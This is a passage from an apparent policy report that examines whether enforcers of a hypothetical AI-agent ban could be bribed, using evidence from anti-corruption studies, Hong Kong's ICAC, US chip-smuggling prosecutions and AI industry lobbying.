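This fits the bribe-or-threat model, because criminals have more threats to carry out if a raise leads more mayors to refuse.

Pulejo and Querubín think the raise may have worked because a better-paid mayor has less use for a bribe. It does not seem to have worked by attracting better candidates. Mayors above and below the line had similar education and experience, and mayors already in office in 2011 behaved differently after the census raised their pay. Fear of losing the next election does not explain the result either, because mayors who could not run again behaved much like those who could.

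The bribes were also small, typically €2,000 to €3,000 in the corruption cases that Italy's anti-corruption authority reviewed. The mayor's raise was about €6,700 a year in the 2023 paper's figures. If a corrupt mayor would lose only one year of that raise, a 31 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter a €3,000 bribe under the honesty condition.

The main weakness is the measure of corruption, since an honest but overworked mayor might price a contract at €39,000 to avoid paperwork, and a raise might lead that mayor to do it. Other rules also change at 5,000 residents, including one that requires more experienced auditors, although attacks were already higher before those auditors took office. Pulejo and Querubín (2025) also report that the effects subside after three years.

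Italy's national government can also dissolve a town council that the mafia has infiltrated. According to *Neutralizing the Tentacles of Organized Crime*, which covers 2010 to 2019, dissolution reduced violence against politicians in those towns for two rounds of elections. Pay raises and dissolution may have had opposite effects on violence because a raise leaves the same mayor in office for criminals to threaten, while dissolution removes the people they had already won over.

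### A pay rise for Ghana's police

In July 2010 Ghana doubled police salaries, partly in the hope of ending bribery on the roads. Customs officers, who stop the same trucks, did not get the raise.

Truck drivers had been recording their bribes since 2006 for a trade project funded by the US government. They paid an average of 27 bribes per trip on the nearly 1,000-kilometre route between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. In *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang used records from more than 2,100 trips and about 45,000 stops. They compared the change in police behaviour after their pay raise with the change among customs officers, then added officers in Burkina Faso to the comparison.

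Relative to customs officers, the police spent 19 percent longer arguing for each bribe after the raise, and the amount they collected per stop rose by 25 to 28 percent, or by 34 percent when the comparison included Burkina Faso. The police also let more trucks through without payment, 19 percent compared with 10 percent before the raise, but drivers paid them more in total per trip.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang credit the explanation they favour to Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra. He told them that the raise had made policemen "more important" people, who now needed an important person's income. By this explanation, the raise increased the income that officers considered normal by more than it increased their pay.

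The honesty condition explains why the raise failed. Ghana doubled salaries without making dismissal noticeably more likely, so an officer who took bribes still risked very little. The condition does not explain why bribes grew.

Evidence from Buenos Aires hospitals also suggests that higher pay needs to come with supervision. Higher wages there reduced corruption in purchasing only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. According to the World Bank paper *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, some cross-country studies link higher public pay to less corruption, while others find no significant effect.

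The Ghanaian result is less secure than the sample of 45,000 stops suggests, because it rests on one raise, for one police force, on one date. If anything else changed for Ghana's police in mid-2010, such as new commanders or new orders about checkpoints, its effects would be mixed up with those of the raise. The drivers also had their papers in order, which was true of only about a third of long-haul trucks. Drivers with something to hide probably paid more, and nobody recorded how the raise affected their bribes.

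### Who chooses the auditor

An AI company might hire a private firm to certify that it was obeying an agent ban. The Indian state of Gujarat has had a similar arrangement since 1996 for its most polluting factories, which must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Under the system's formal safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical plant cost about 40,000. Auditors who charged less than the work cost were probably skipping some of the tests.

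Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that appeared to need such an audit in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half for a two-year, four-part reform.

The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the real cost of the work and did not depend on the results. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got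 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants outside the reform, without warning the auditors. The table shows the results for soot and dust from boilers at those plants, where the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Plants under the old system | Auditors' reports | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
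| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Auditors were apparently inventing readings that met the legal limit but were not so good that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80 percent.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at the plants in the reform. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Higher pay alone was probably not enough either, since a firm that was honest because it had more money would have been honest at all of its plants.

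The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reform plants than at the others. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme values reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, since the plants had long records of violations.

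Plants cleaned up because the regulator had strong powers and used them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. More accurate reports would have achieved little if the regulator had ignored them.

The experiment could not show which part of the reform made audits more accurate, because every reform plant got all four parts. Two findings suggest that the pay incentive and the checks both helped. Reported pollution at the reform plants jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. And auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked at one plant outside the reform reported more accurately at other plants outside it. Duflo and colleagues think each part works better with the others. A plant can add a bribe to a well-paid auditor's fee if nobody repeats the readings, and checks do less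 good if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to find work.

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing random assignment by itself. In 2011 the government stopped letting mayors choose the auditors of their towns' budgets and began assigning auditors at random, town by town as the old auditors' terms ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. The gains were largest where politicians had been most likely to capture the auditor, and they were also larger where the auditors had more expertise. An independent auditor who does not understand the accounts is not much use, and neither would be an independent inspector who could not tell an AI agent from a lawful AI service.

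### Certain audits in Indonesia

An audit may also fail because officials caught stealing could give the auditor a share of the money. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested whether this would happen in 608 Javanese villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money.

The government normally audited about 4 percent of such projects. Before construction began, Olken told officials in randomly chosen groups of villages that government auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

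Olken then measured theft by digging up the roads. Engineers cut ten small holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while other staff asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He counted the difference between the estimated cost and the village's reported spending as missing money. Since some sand always blows away, he also built four short roads without theft to see how much material normally disappears.

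In villages that were not promised an audit, about 28 percent of the road money was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this by about 8 percentage points, or roughly $700 on an average project of about $8,900. In another part of the experiment, Olken sent villagers hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, some with anonymous comment forms, but this had little effect on overall theft.

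Even when an audit was certain, almost 20 percent of the money was missing. Auditors reported problems in 90 percent of villages, but these were usually things like a missing receipt or an improper tender, which would not convict anyone. The chance of punishment was therefore much lower than the chance of an audit. Audits had the strongest effect where the village head faced an election within two years, which suggests that officials feared voters more than prosecutors.

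In the villages that expected audits, more relatives of project officials got jobs on the road. The auditors examined the accounts and the construction but did not ask whether workers were related to officials. Olken notes that relatives might also have been better or more reliable workers. But if officials used the jobs to replace money they could no longer steal, an AI company that could no longer bribe an inspector might similarly offer a job to the inspector's daughter.

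The estimate is fairly imprecise, and in one version of the analysis it drops to about 5 points and could be due to chance. The experiment also followed only one round of construction. Village officials and auditors who met every year would have had more time to start colluding.

### Hong Kong after 1974

Unlike these reforms, Hong Kong's had to deal with a police force that organised its own bribery, funded largely by illegal markets. In the 1960s and early 1970s, police syndicates collected regular payments from gambling dens, drug dealers and brothels and shared them out by rank. Officers compared the system to a bus that they could board or run alongside but should never stand in front of, meaning that they could take part or stay out of it but should not interfere.

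Hong Kong's police investigated corruption in their own ranks until a scandal in 1973. Peter Godber, a British chief superintendent, could not explain a fortune of more than HK$4 million, several times what he had earned in his police career. While he was under investigation, he used his police pass to get through the airport and flew to London. Crowds protested. In February 1974 the governor, Murray MacLehose, opened the Independent Commission Against Corruption, which answered to him and had no connection with the police. It brought Godber back the next year, and a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

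The commission could make arrests, search premises and examine bank accounts. It could also use a 1971 law that made unexplained wealth a crime. An official who lived beyond his salary had to explain where the money came from, and prosecutors did not have to prove that any particular person had bribed him. In Philadelphia, by contrast, investigators had to connect policemen's unexplained deposits to bootleggers. A law against unexplained wealth also puts innocent officials with poor records at risk. As a check, the commission needed the consent of the colony's chief law officer to bring bribery charges. Other staff looked for weaknesses in government departments' procedures and taught the public to report bribes.

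By 1977 the commission was breaking up whole police syndicates, and many officers expected to be next. On 28 October thousands of them protested, and a group broke into the commission's offices and beat up staff. A week later MacLehose announced that the commission would normally not pursue offences committed before 1 January 1977. The amnesty did not cover people already facing charges or those who had fled abroad, and it allowed an exception for very serious crimes.

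The amnesty was partly a surrender, but it also gave corrupt officers a reason to stop. Before it, an officer who had taken bribes for ten years had little reason to stop, because the commission could still imprison him for those years. He also had every reason to protect colleagues who knew about him. After the amnesty, he risked prison only if he carried on. In Olken's model of self-reinforcing corruption, a change like this can have a lasting effect on a whole force. But when some officers demanded more, the legislature met in emergency session and made it possible to dismiss them on the spot for disobeying orders. In 1978 the government forced more than a hundred officers into retirement.

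The change seems to have lasted. By the commission's count, complaints of corruption against the police fell from more than 1,400 in 1974 to fewer than 500 in the mid-2000s, while the city's population grew by more than half. As a measure of corruption, complaints have the same weakness as the dismissals of the 1920s, since people may have given up complaining. But investigators have continued to catch individual corrupt officers without exposing another collection system on the old scale, and international surveys have for decades ranked Hong Kong among the least corrupt places in the world.

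Hong Kong is therefore the strongest evidence that a government can greatly reduce police corruption without legalising the trades that pay for it. Drug dealing and private casinos remained illegal. But the government legalised off-course betting on horse races at about the time the commission opened, which took customers away from illegal bookmakers. The city was also getting richer, and police pay rose. Because Hong Kong is a single case, nobody can say how much of the improvement each of these changes produced.

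The commission had another advantage that would be hard to copy. London appointed the governor, so he did not need campaign money from gambling bosses or votes from the policemen's friends. In Chicago, the politicians who could have created such a body were often corrupt themselves. A Mexican president could have created one too, but might have appointed a corrupt official such as García Luna to run it.

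### Whether larger profits cause more corruption

These reforms changed how easy it was to bribe an official but not the profit from breaking the rules, so they cannot show that larger illegal profits cause more corruption. A direct test would measure bribery before and after a sudden change in profits unrelated to local officials, such as a jump in the price of cocaine or the closure of a smuggling route.

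The best-known studies of such shocks measure violence instead. Economists have used cocaine seizures in Colombia to help explain changes in the number of killings in Mexico. Fuel theft allows a similar comparison, because thieves need to be near a pipeline. *Why are Mexican politicians being assassinated?* uses data from 2000 to 2021 and reports that political candidates were more likely to be murdered near pipelines that drug trafficking organisations used for oil theft.

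Killings are a poor measure of bribery. The Italian study found more attacks on politicians who seemed to have become more honest, so a rise in violence could mean that criminals were bribing more officials or fewer. The drivers' records in Ghana are closer to what is needed because they include individual bribes that never came to court. Similar records from smugglers, before and after a change in the price of their goods, would test the claim much better than another count of killings.

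For now, the claim that profits cause corruption depends on the bribery models and on histories such as Chicago's. These give reasonable support for the idea that higher profits lead to more corruption, but no good basis for estimating how much corruption would rise if profits doubled.

### From small bribes to very large ones

A Ghanaian policeman collected less than a dollar at a typical stop, and an Italian official perhaps €3,000 for a contract. Someone who wanted to run a banned AI agent might offer far more. As bribes grow, a fixed pay premium like the Italian raise quickly becomes a weaker deterrent. The table uses the honesty condition to calculate how likely detection must be to deter bribes of different sizes if an official would lose €6,700, the yearly value of the raise, if caught.

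| Bribe | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| €3,000 | 31% |
| €30,000 | 82% |
| €300,000 | 98% |
| €3 million | 99.8% |

The accuracy bonus in Gujarat has the same limit. The best-paid auditors earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the worst-paid. That was enough to matter to auditors who charged a few hundred dollars for a false report, but a company with millions at stake could easily compensate an auditor for losing it.

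Random assignment and repeat readings should hold up somewhat better, because they make a bribe harder to arrange as well as more expensive. A plant in Gujarat did not know in advance who its auditor would be or whether an engineer would return to repeat the readings. To be safe, it would have had to find out who the engineer was and bribe them too. But nobody has tested this against an opponent that could afford to bribe everyone involved. The engineers in the experiment apparently stayed honest for two years, but the plants had little time to get to know them and little money to offer.

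Hong Kong's police syndicates handled much larger sums, and the commission succeeded against them. But the syndicates took that money in many small weekly payments, which required collectors, lists and bank accounts, and anyone involved could inform on the others. A company with an illegal agent might need only one favour, such as a false entry in a cloud provider's records, and could buy it with a single payment.

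The commission has also caught officials who took large payments from lawful companies. Rafael Hui, the city's second-highest official from 2005 to 2007, took millions of Hong Kong dollars from property developers. The commission arrested him in 2012, and a court sent him to prison in 2014, seven years after he left office. Such a late prison sentence may still deter other officials, but it would not have stopped an AI agent that had been running in the meantime.

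## Court cases and interviews about the enforcement of AI rules

No country has banned autonomous agents, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and exporters need a licence from the Department of Commerce. The rule creates prohibition profits because some Chinese buyers will pay extra for chips they cannot get legally. Its enforcement depends on government inspectors and compliance staff at private companies, much as an agent ban would.

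### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) is a California company that builds servers for data centres. Many of the servers contain Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the leading chips for training AI models. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors called a "fixer".

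Sun has since pleaded guilty. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial. Chang is a fugitive. No court has yet tested the allegations against Liaw or Chang.

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang told executives of a front company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for their own use. Super Micro delivered the servers, a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes, and the servers went to China without a licence. The front company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, though some of them may not have reached China. At least $510 million worth did so in about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, or roughly $24 million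 a day.

Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close account of the March indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to suggest that the front company had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying.

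The auditors also expected to see the servers. Prosecutors say the conspirators filled rented warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of the real machines, and showed some of them to Super Micro's auditors in August 2025. They used some of the dummies again that December for a Department of Commerce inspection. Before the inspector came, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them to the dummies and their boxes.

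The display may not have fooled the inspector. The Justice Department describes it as an attempt to pass the inspection. In December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche said the investigation had lasted more than a year, so the investigation may have begun before the inspector reached the warehouse.

Blanche was announcing a new indictment that replaced the first and added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who is also a fugitive, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and for customers in China. Prosecutors say some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. They also say one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to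 AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

The new indictment charges Liaw, Chang and Shao with conspiring to break export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) lists one count of each charge against each defendant and no bribery charges. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He admitted the same three conspiracies and a fourth, to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026).

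Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says that the alleged conduct broke company policy and that the company has cooperated fully with investigators. Supermicro's chief executive later argued that the defendants had deceived the company too.

### Deceived inspectors and a friendly auditor

Showing an inspector a dummy server is deception, and it works best on an honest inspector, because someone who believes the servers are in the warehouse will write a convincing report and defend it later. The refilled whisky barrels in St. Louis worked the same way. Paying the inspector more would not have helped against either trick, but choosing boxes at random and switching the machines on might have.

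In an allegation that comes closer to corruption, prosecutors say Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor to review the front company. Digitimes also reports this. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, the indictment describes a Super Micro auditor who should have been at an inspection but was enjoying himself elsewhere at the front company's expense.

If the auditor accepted the entertainment in return for staying away, it was a bribe in the sense used here, even though the auditor was a private employee. But the allegation does not establish that this happened. The auditor may have neglected the job, and companies often entertain visitors. The auditor is not a defendant, and prosecutors have not charged anyone in the case with bribery.

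The lack of a bribery charge is only weak evidence that no bribe took place. The main US federal bribery law covers public officials, and no general federal law prohibits bribing a private employee. Prosecutors usually have to charge such bribes as fraud or rely on state law. In this case they already had an export charge with a maximum sentence of 20 years, so they had little to gain from adding a charge that required proving what the auditor was thinking.

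An evening's entertainment costs much less than thousands of replica servers. If prosecutors are right about both, the dummies suggest that the conspirators could not rely on money to make every auditor overlook the scheme, and had to prepare for one who would come and count the servers.

An executive may have reason to weaken a company's controls even without a bribe. Prosecutors say the alleged smuggling scheme was meant to increase sales. Liaw, Super Micro's cofounder, owned 2.6 percent of the company, according to Gerut's *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (2026). The Stack's *Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use* put the value of his shares at $464 million. A stake of that size gains $26 million when extra sales add $1 billion to the company's value. This isn't evidence that Liaw did what prosecutors allege, but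 it shows why compliance staff can come under pressure from their superiors. A cloud provider enforcing an agent ban would have the same problem, because a customer running an illegal agent would also be renting a lot of chips.

A company that chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, can replace one that objects. Ernst & Young, Super Micro's financial auditor, resigned in October 2024, saying it could no longer rely on what the company's managers told it, and Super Micro hired another firm. A special committee of one board member found no evidence of fraud and said the facts did not support the resignation, though it also recommended replacing the chief financial officer. Ernst & Young was checking the accounts, so its resignation is not evidence of smuggling.

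Nvidia also acts as an enforcer when it decides which customers can receive its chips. It put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said it did so because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. Huang also told a Senate committee that he had continued a romantic relationship with a former Megaspeed executive after that decision, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). The charges do not accuse Huang or Nvidia of direct involvement. But a personal relationship can give an enforcer a conflict of interest without any payment, so an investigator who looked only for money would miss it.

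### Other chip cases, and why smugglers may not need bribes yet

Several other American cases are similar. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department said he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send chips to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, faces conspiracy and money-laundering charges over more than $300 million worth of servers allegedly routed through Malaysia and Singapore, as Hart reports in *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (2026).

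In none of these cases, including Super Micro's, have prosecutors charged a public official with taking a bribe.

One possible reason is that smugglers seldom meet an official worth bribing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that a single US export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. As with the police captain in the whisky example, an official's cooperation is worth no more than the losses the official can prevent. If a smuggler ships $10 million worth of servers with a 2 percent chance of losing them to an inspection, removing that risk is worth at most $200,000. If inspections stopped half of all shipments, removing the risk would be worth up to $5 million.

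The lack of bribery charges under a lightly enforced rule is weak evidence about whether a strict ban would lead to bribery. According to The Next Web, the US bureau that runs the export controls received a 23 percent budget increase for 2026, with money set aside for policing semiconductors. Better inspections would make dummy servers less useful, and smugglers might then try to bribe the inspectors.

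Prosecutors have probably seen only part of the trade. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Next Web article cites a Financial Times estimate that about $1 billion of advanced chips reached China in the three months after the last major tightening of the rules. If the Super Micro indictment is right, one scheme moved half that amount in about three weeks, which suggests estimates of the whole trade may be too low.

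### Two lab insiders

In May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files describing the chips, networks and software that the company uses to train AI models. According to his indictment, Ding pasted the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He copied more than a thousand files in about a year.

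In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that the documents could not be trade secrets, because thousands of Google employees had access to them.

Prosecutors said Ding wanted to profit from the technology himself and to benefit China. They did not call his conduct bribery. A Chinese start-up had offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, and he later founded his own AI company. He also applied to a Chinese government talent programme, writing that he hoped to help China build computing systems that matched the world's best. Much of his expected reward was therefore a business he would own, which rules against bribes do not cover.

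Google found the uploads only at the end of December 2023, about 19 months after the first one, when it learned that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing. A colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, so Ding appeared to be working there while he was in China. Until that December, Ding's experience would have suggested that Google was unlikely to catch him, so even a heavy penalty might have done little to deter him.

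The second insider case is much less clear. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* that police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. The case is not evidence that anyone paid the engineer, because the accusation is about secret recording and no court has established a motive.

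Google and OpenAI were the alleged victims, so both had good reason to help investigators. If an employee helped a company hide a banned agent, the company would have no reason to report it and would control most of the evidence, including the access records and the employee's messages. Trade secret cases therefore probably overstate how easily outsiders could catch an insider who broke an agent ban with the company's approval.

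### Changing the rules instead of breaking them

The Super Micro indictment of March 2026 covers three kinds of Nvidia chip, and one of them, the H200, had become easier to sell legally to China by then. In December 2025 the White House said it would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and the next month the Department of Commerce began considering applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Huang had publicly called the export controls a failure earlier in 2025.

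A change like this is worth far more to a chipmaker than a corrupt inspector is, because it covers every shipment and nobody risks prison. Nvidia also has less reason than Lessing's traffickers to leave the campaigning to others. Hart cites estimates that Nvidia had 70 to 86 percent of the AI chip market by revenue in 2026, so it would keep most of the benefit.

None of this proves capture, because the government had its own reasons, including a share of the sales revenue and a wish to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. A rule can match a company's wishes because the company persuaded officials, because it captured them, or because they already agreed.

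For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies gain influence in the United States. The table shows the six channels the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | What companies do | Experts who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials and make their case directly | 13 |
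| Academic capture | Influence research through money and access | 10 |
| Information management | Control what officials can learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to prestigious firms and people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |

The six do not include bribery. The experts mostly worried that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

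The numbers count how many experts thought of each channel and don't measure how well it works. A single conversation between a chief executive and a president might matter more than a hundred lobbying visits. Seventeen people are also too few to represent the field, and many channels are hard to observe from outside. The study is more useful as a list of what to investigate than as a measurement of capture.

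Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used a larger set of records to test whether regulated companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match, which scholars call information capture. They collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

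In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

The word "alone" matters because anybody can read a public comment, so a company has good reason to make its more delicate requests elsewhere. The study also counts what commenters cited but does not test what officials did with it. Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules across federal agencies, and a company could have that influence without citing any papers.

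### Lobbying, job moves and a leaked bill

AI companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly since Wei's interviews. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also reported spending about $3 million in 2025.

Election spending is much larger. In August 2025 investors and technology executives started Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who favour lighter AI regulation. It began with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The industry is funding both sides, which makes it harder for any one company to capture Congress but also means candidates on both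 sides may depend on AI money.

People have also moved in both directions between government and AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly ran the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, until February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, also joined Anthropic that year. Michael Kratsios was a senior official in the first Trump administration, then worked for the data company Scale AI, and has led the White House science office since 2025.

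These moves are lawful, and they are not evidence that anyone did a company a favour. They also bring people who understand AI into government. But an official who hopes for a job at an AI company may go easier on it, even without any agreement between them. Becker and Stigler's wage premium does not deter this, because the official is not risking dismissal. Raising government pay enough to compete with AI companies would make fewer officials want to leave, but it would be very expensive.

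In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators of AI models would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

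Companies often draft bills, and Anthropic's would have added federal rules where there were none. Licensing evaluators would not have guaranteed their honesty, since Gujarat's auditors invented readings even though they could lose their licences. The court requirement matters more for corruption, because a company has less reason to bribe an inspector whose report cannot stop it until a judge finds an imminent catastrophe. Enforcers can therefore be honest under a law that is too weak to restrain anyone.

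The leak also showed that making drafts public can limit this kind of influence. The draft had been passing privately between Anthropic and congressional offices. Once critics could read it, they objected to particular clauses, and Anthropic responded within days.

### Who else understands the technology

Companies reply that regulators need their help. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in a television interview in May 2023 that nobody in government could get AI rules right. He said the industry should work out roughly what the rules should be before the government built a regulatory structure around them.

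Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies often lack the expertise to regulate new technologies and have to get it from the companies they regulate. Large companies gain a lot from a favourable rule, while the cost is spread over millions of people who each have little reason to fight it. Dickinson therefore expects rules written for a particular technology to favour the largest firms, and prefers general laws on fraud, injury and contracts.

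An agent ban would be the sort of specific rule he warns about. Officials would have to define an agent, and each company would want a definition that excluded its own products. But general laws mostly punish harm after it has happened, and a right to sue will not satisfy someone who wants a ban because a single agent could cause a catastrophe.

Officials do need expertise. In Italy, independent auditors improved town budgets more when they understood the accounts. But the companies' argument is a better reason to consult them than to let them write the rules. If officials badly needed the industry's knowledge, one might also expect company comments to contain more evidence than everyone else's, but Tran and colleagues found that they contained less. Companies may be sharing their most useful information in private, where outsiders cannot check what officials are told, or that information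 may consist of experience that has no published source to cite.

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society with non-industry funding, and adopting stricter ethics and transparency rules. These measures would let officials consult a company while still questioning what it tells them.

### What prosecutions and interviews miss

Deception is more likely than bribery to reach court, because a deceived inspector will usually help investigators once the trick is discovered, while a bribed inspector has a strong motive to keep quiet. Suppose smugglers deceive inspectors 50 times and bribe them 50 times, and investigators expose one deception in five but only one bribe in twenty. Investigators would expose ten deceptions and two or three bribes. Someone who counted those cases would conclude that smugglers use deception about four times as often as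 bribery, when they use both equally.

The cases also come almost entirely from American prosecutors, who can most easily reach people and records in the United States. The servers in these cases allegedly passed through warehouses in Southeast Asia. If a local customs officer took money to ignore a shipment, the officer's own government would be responsible for prosecuting the bribery, and it might have little interest in enforcing American export rules. US law makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials, but President Trump paused new investigations under that law in February 2025, and prosecutors resumed them that June under narrower guidelines.

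Court evidence also lags behind events. The alleged Super Micro sales began in 2024, the first charges came in 2026, and Liaw has not yet gone to trial. Evidence of a bribe could still appear at the trial, or in testimony from Sun if he has agreed to cooperate. Bribes that smugglers paid in 2026 may not come up in court until near the end of the decade.

Interviews can cover lawful influence that would never be prosecuted, but they depend on what people know and are willing to discuss. An expert outside government may not hear about a private meeting, and an official hoping for a job at an AI company is unlikely to volunteer that this has affected a decision. Wei and colleagues asked mainly about how companies influence policy, so their interviews provide little evidence about an inspector alone in a warehouse or a compliance officer whose boss wants a shipment released.

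## Estimates of what an agent ban's enforcers could be offered

Nobody has yet had a reason to bribe an enforcer to overlook a banned agent, so any estimate of what such bribes would cost is illustrative. The estimate below uses a few publicly available numbers and several made-up ones in the honesty condition, which gives the smallest bribe that would tempt an enforcer who cares only about money.

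### The price of four people

Suppose investigators who discovered a bribe would seize it, and the person who took it would lose another $5 million, counting lost pay, a forfeited pension or shares, fines, and whatever the person would give to stay out of prison. With a one-in-two chance of discovery, the person needs a bribe of at least $5 million to break even on average. If four such people have to cooperate, the violator needs at least $20 million. With a nine-in-ten chance of discovery, each person needs at least $45 million, for a total of $180 million.

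The table assumes that a scheme either stays secret or is discovered in full. The last column shows the smallest potential gain that would make the scheme worthwhile for the violator, if discovery would wipe out the gain but bring no further fine.

| Chance of discovery | Smallest bribe per person | Bribes for four people | Gain the violator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | $340,000 | $1.4 million | $1.5 million |
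| 50% | $5 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| 90% | $45 million | $180 million | $1.8 billion |
| 99% | $495 million | $2 billion | $198 billion |

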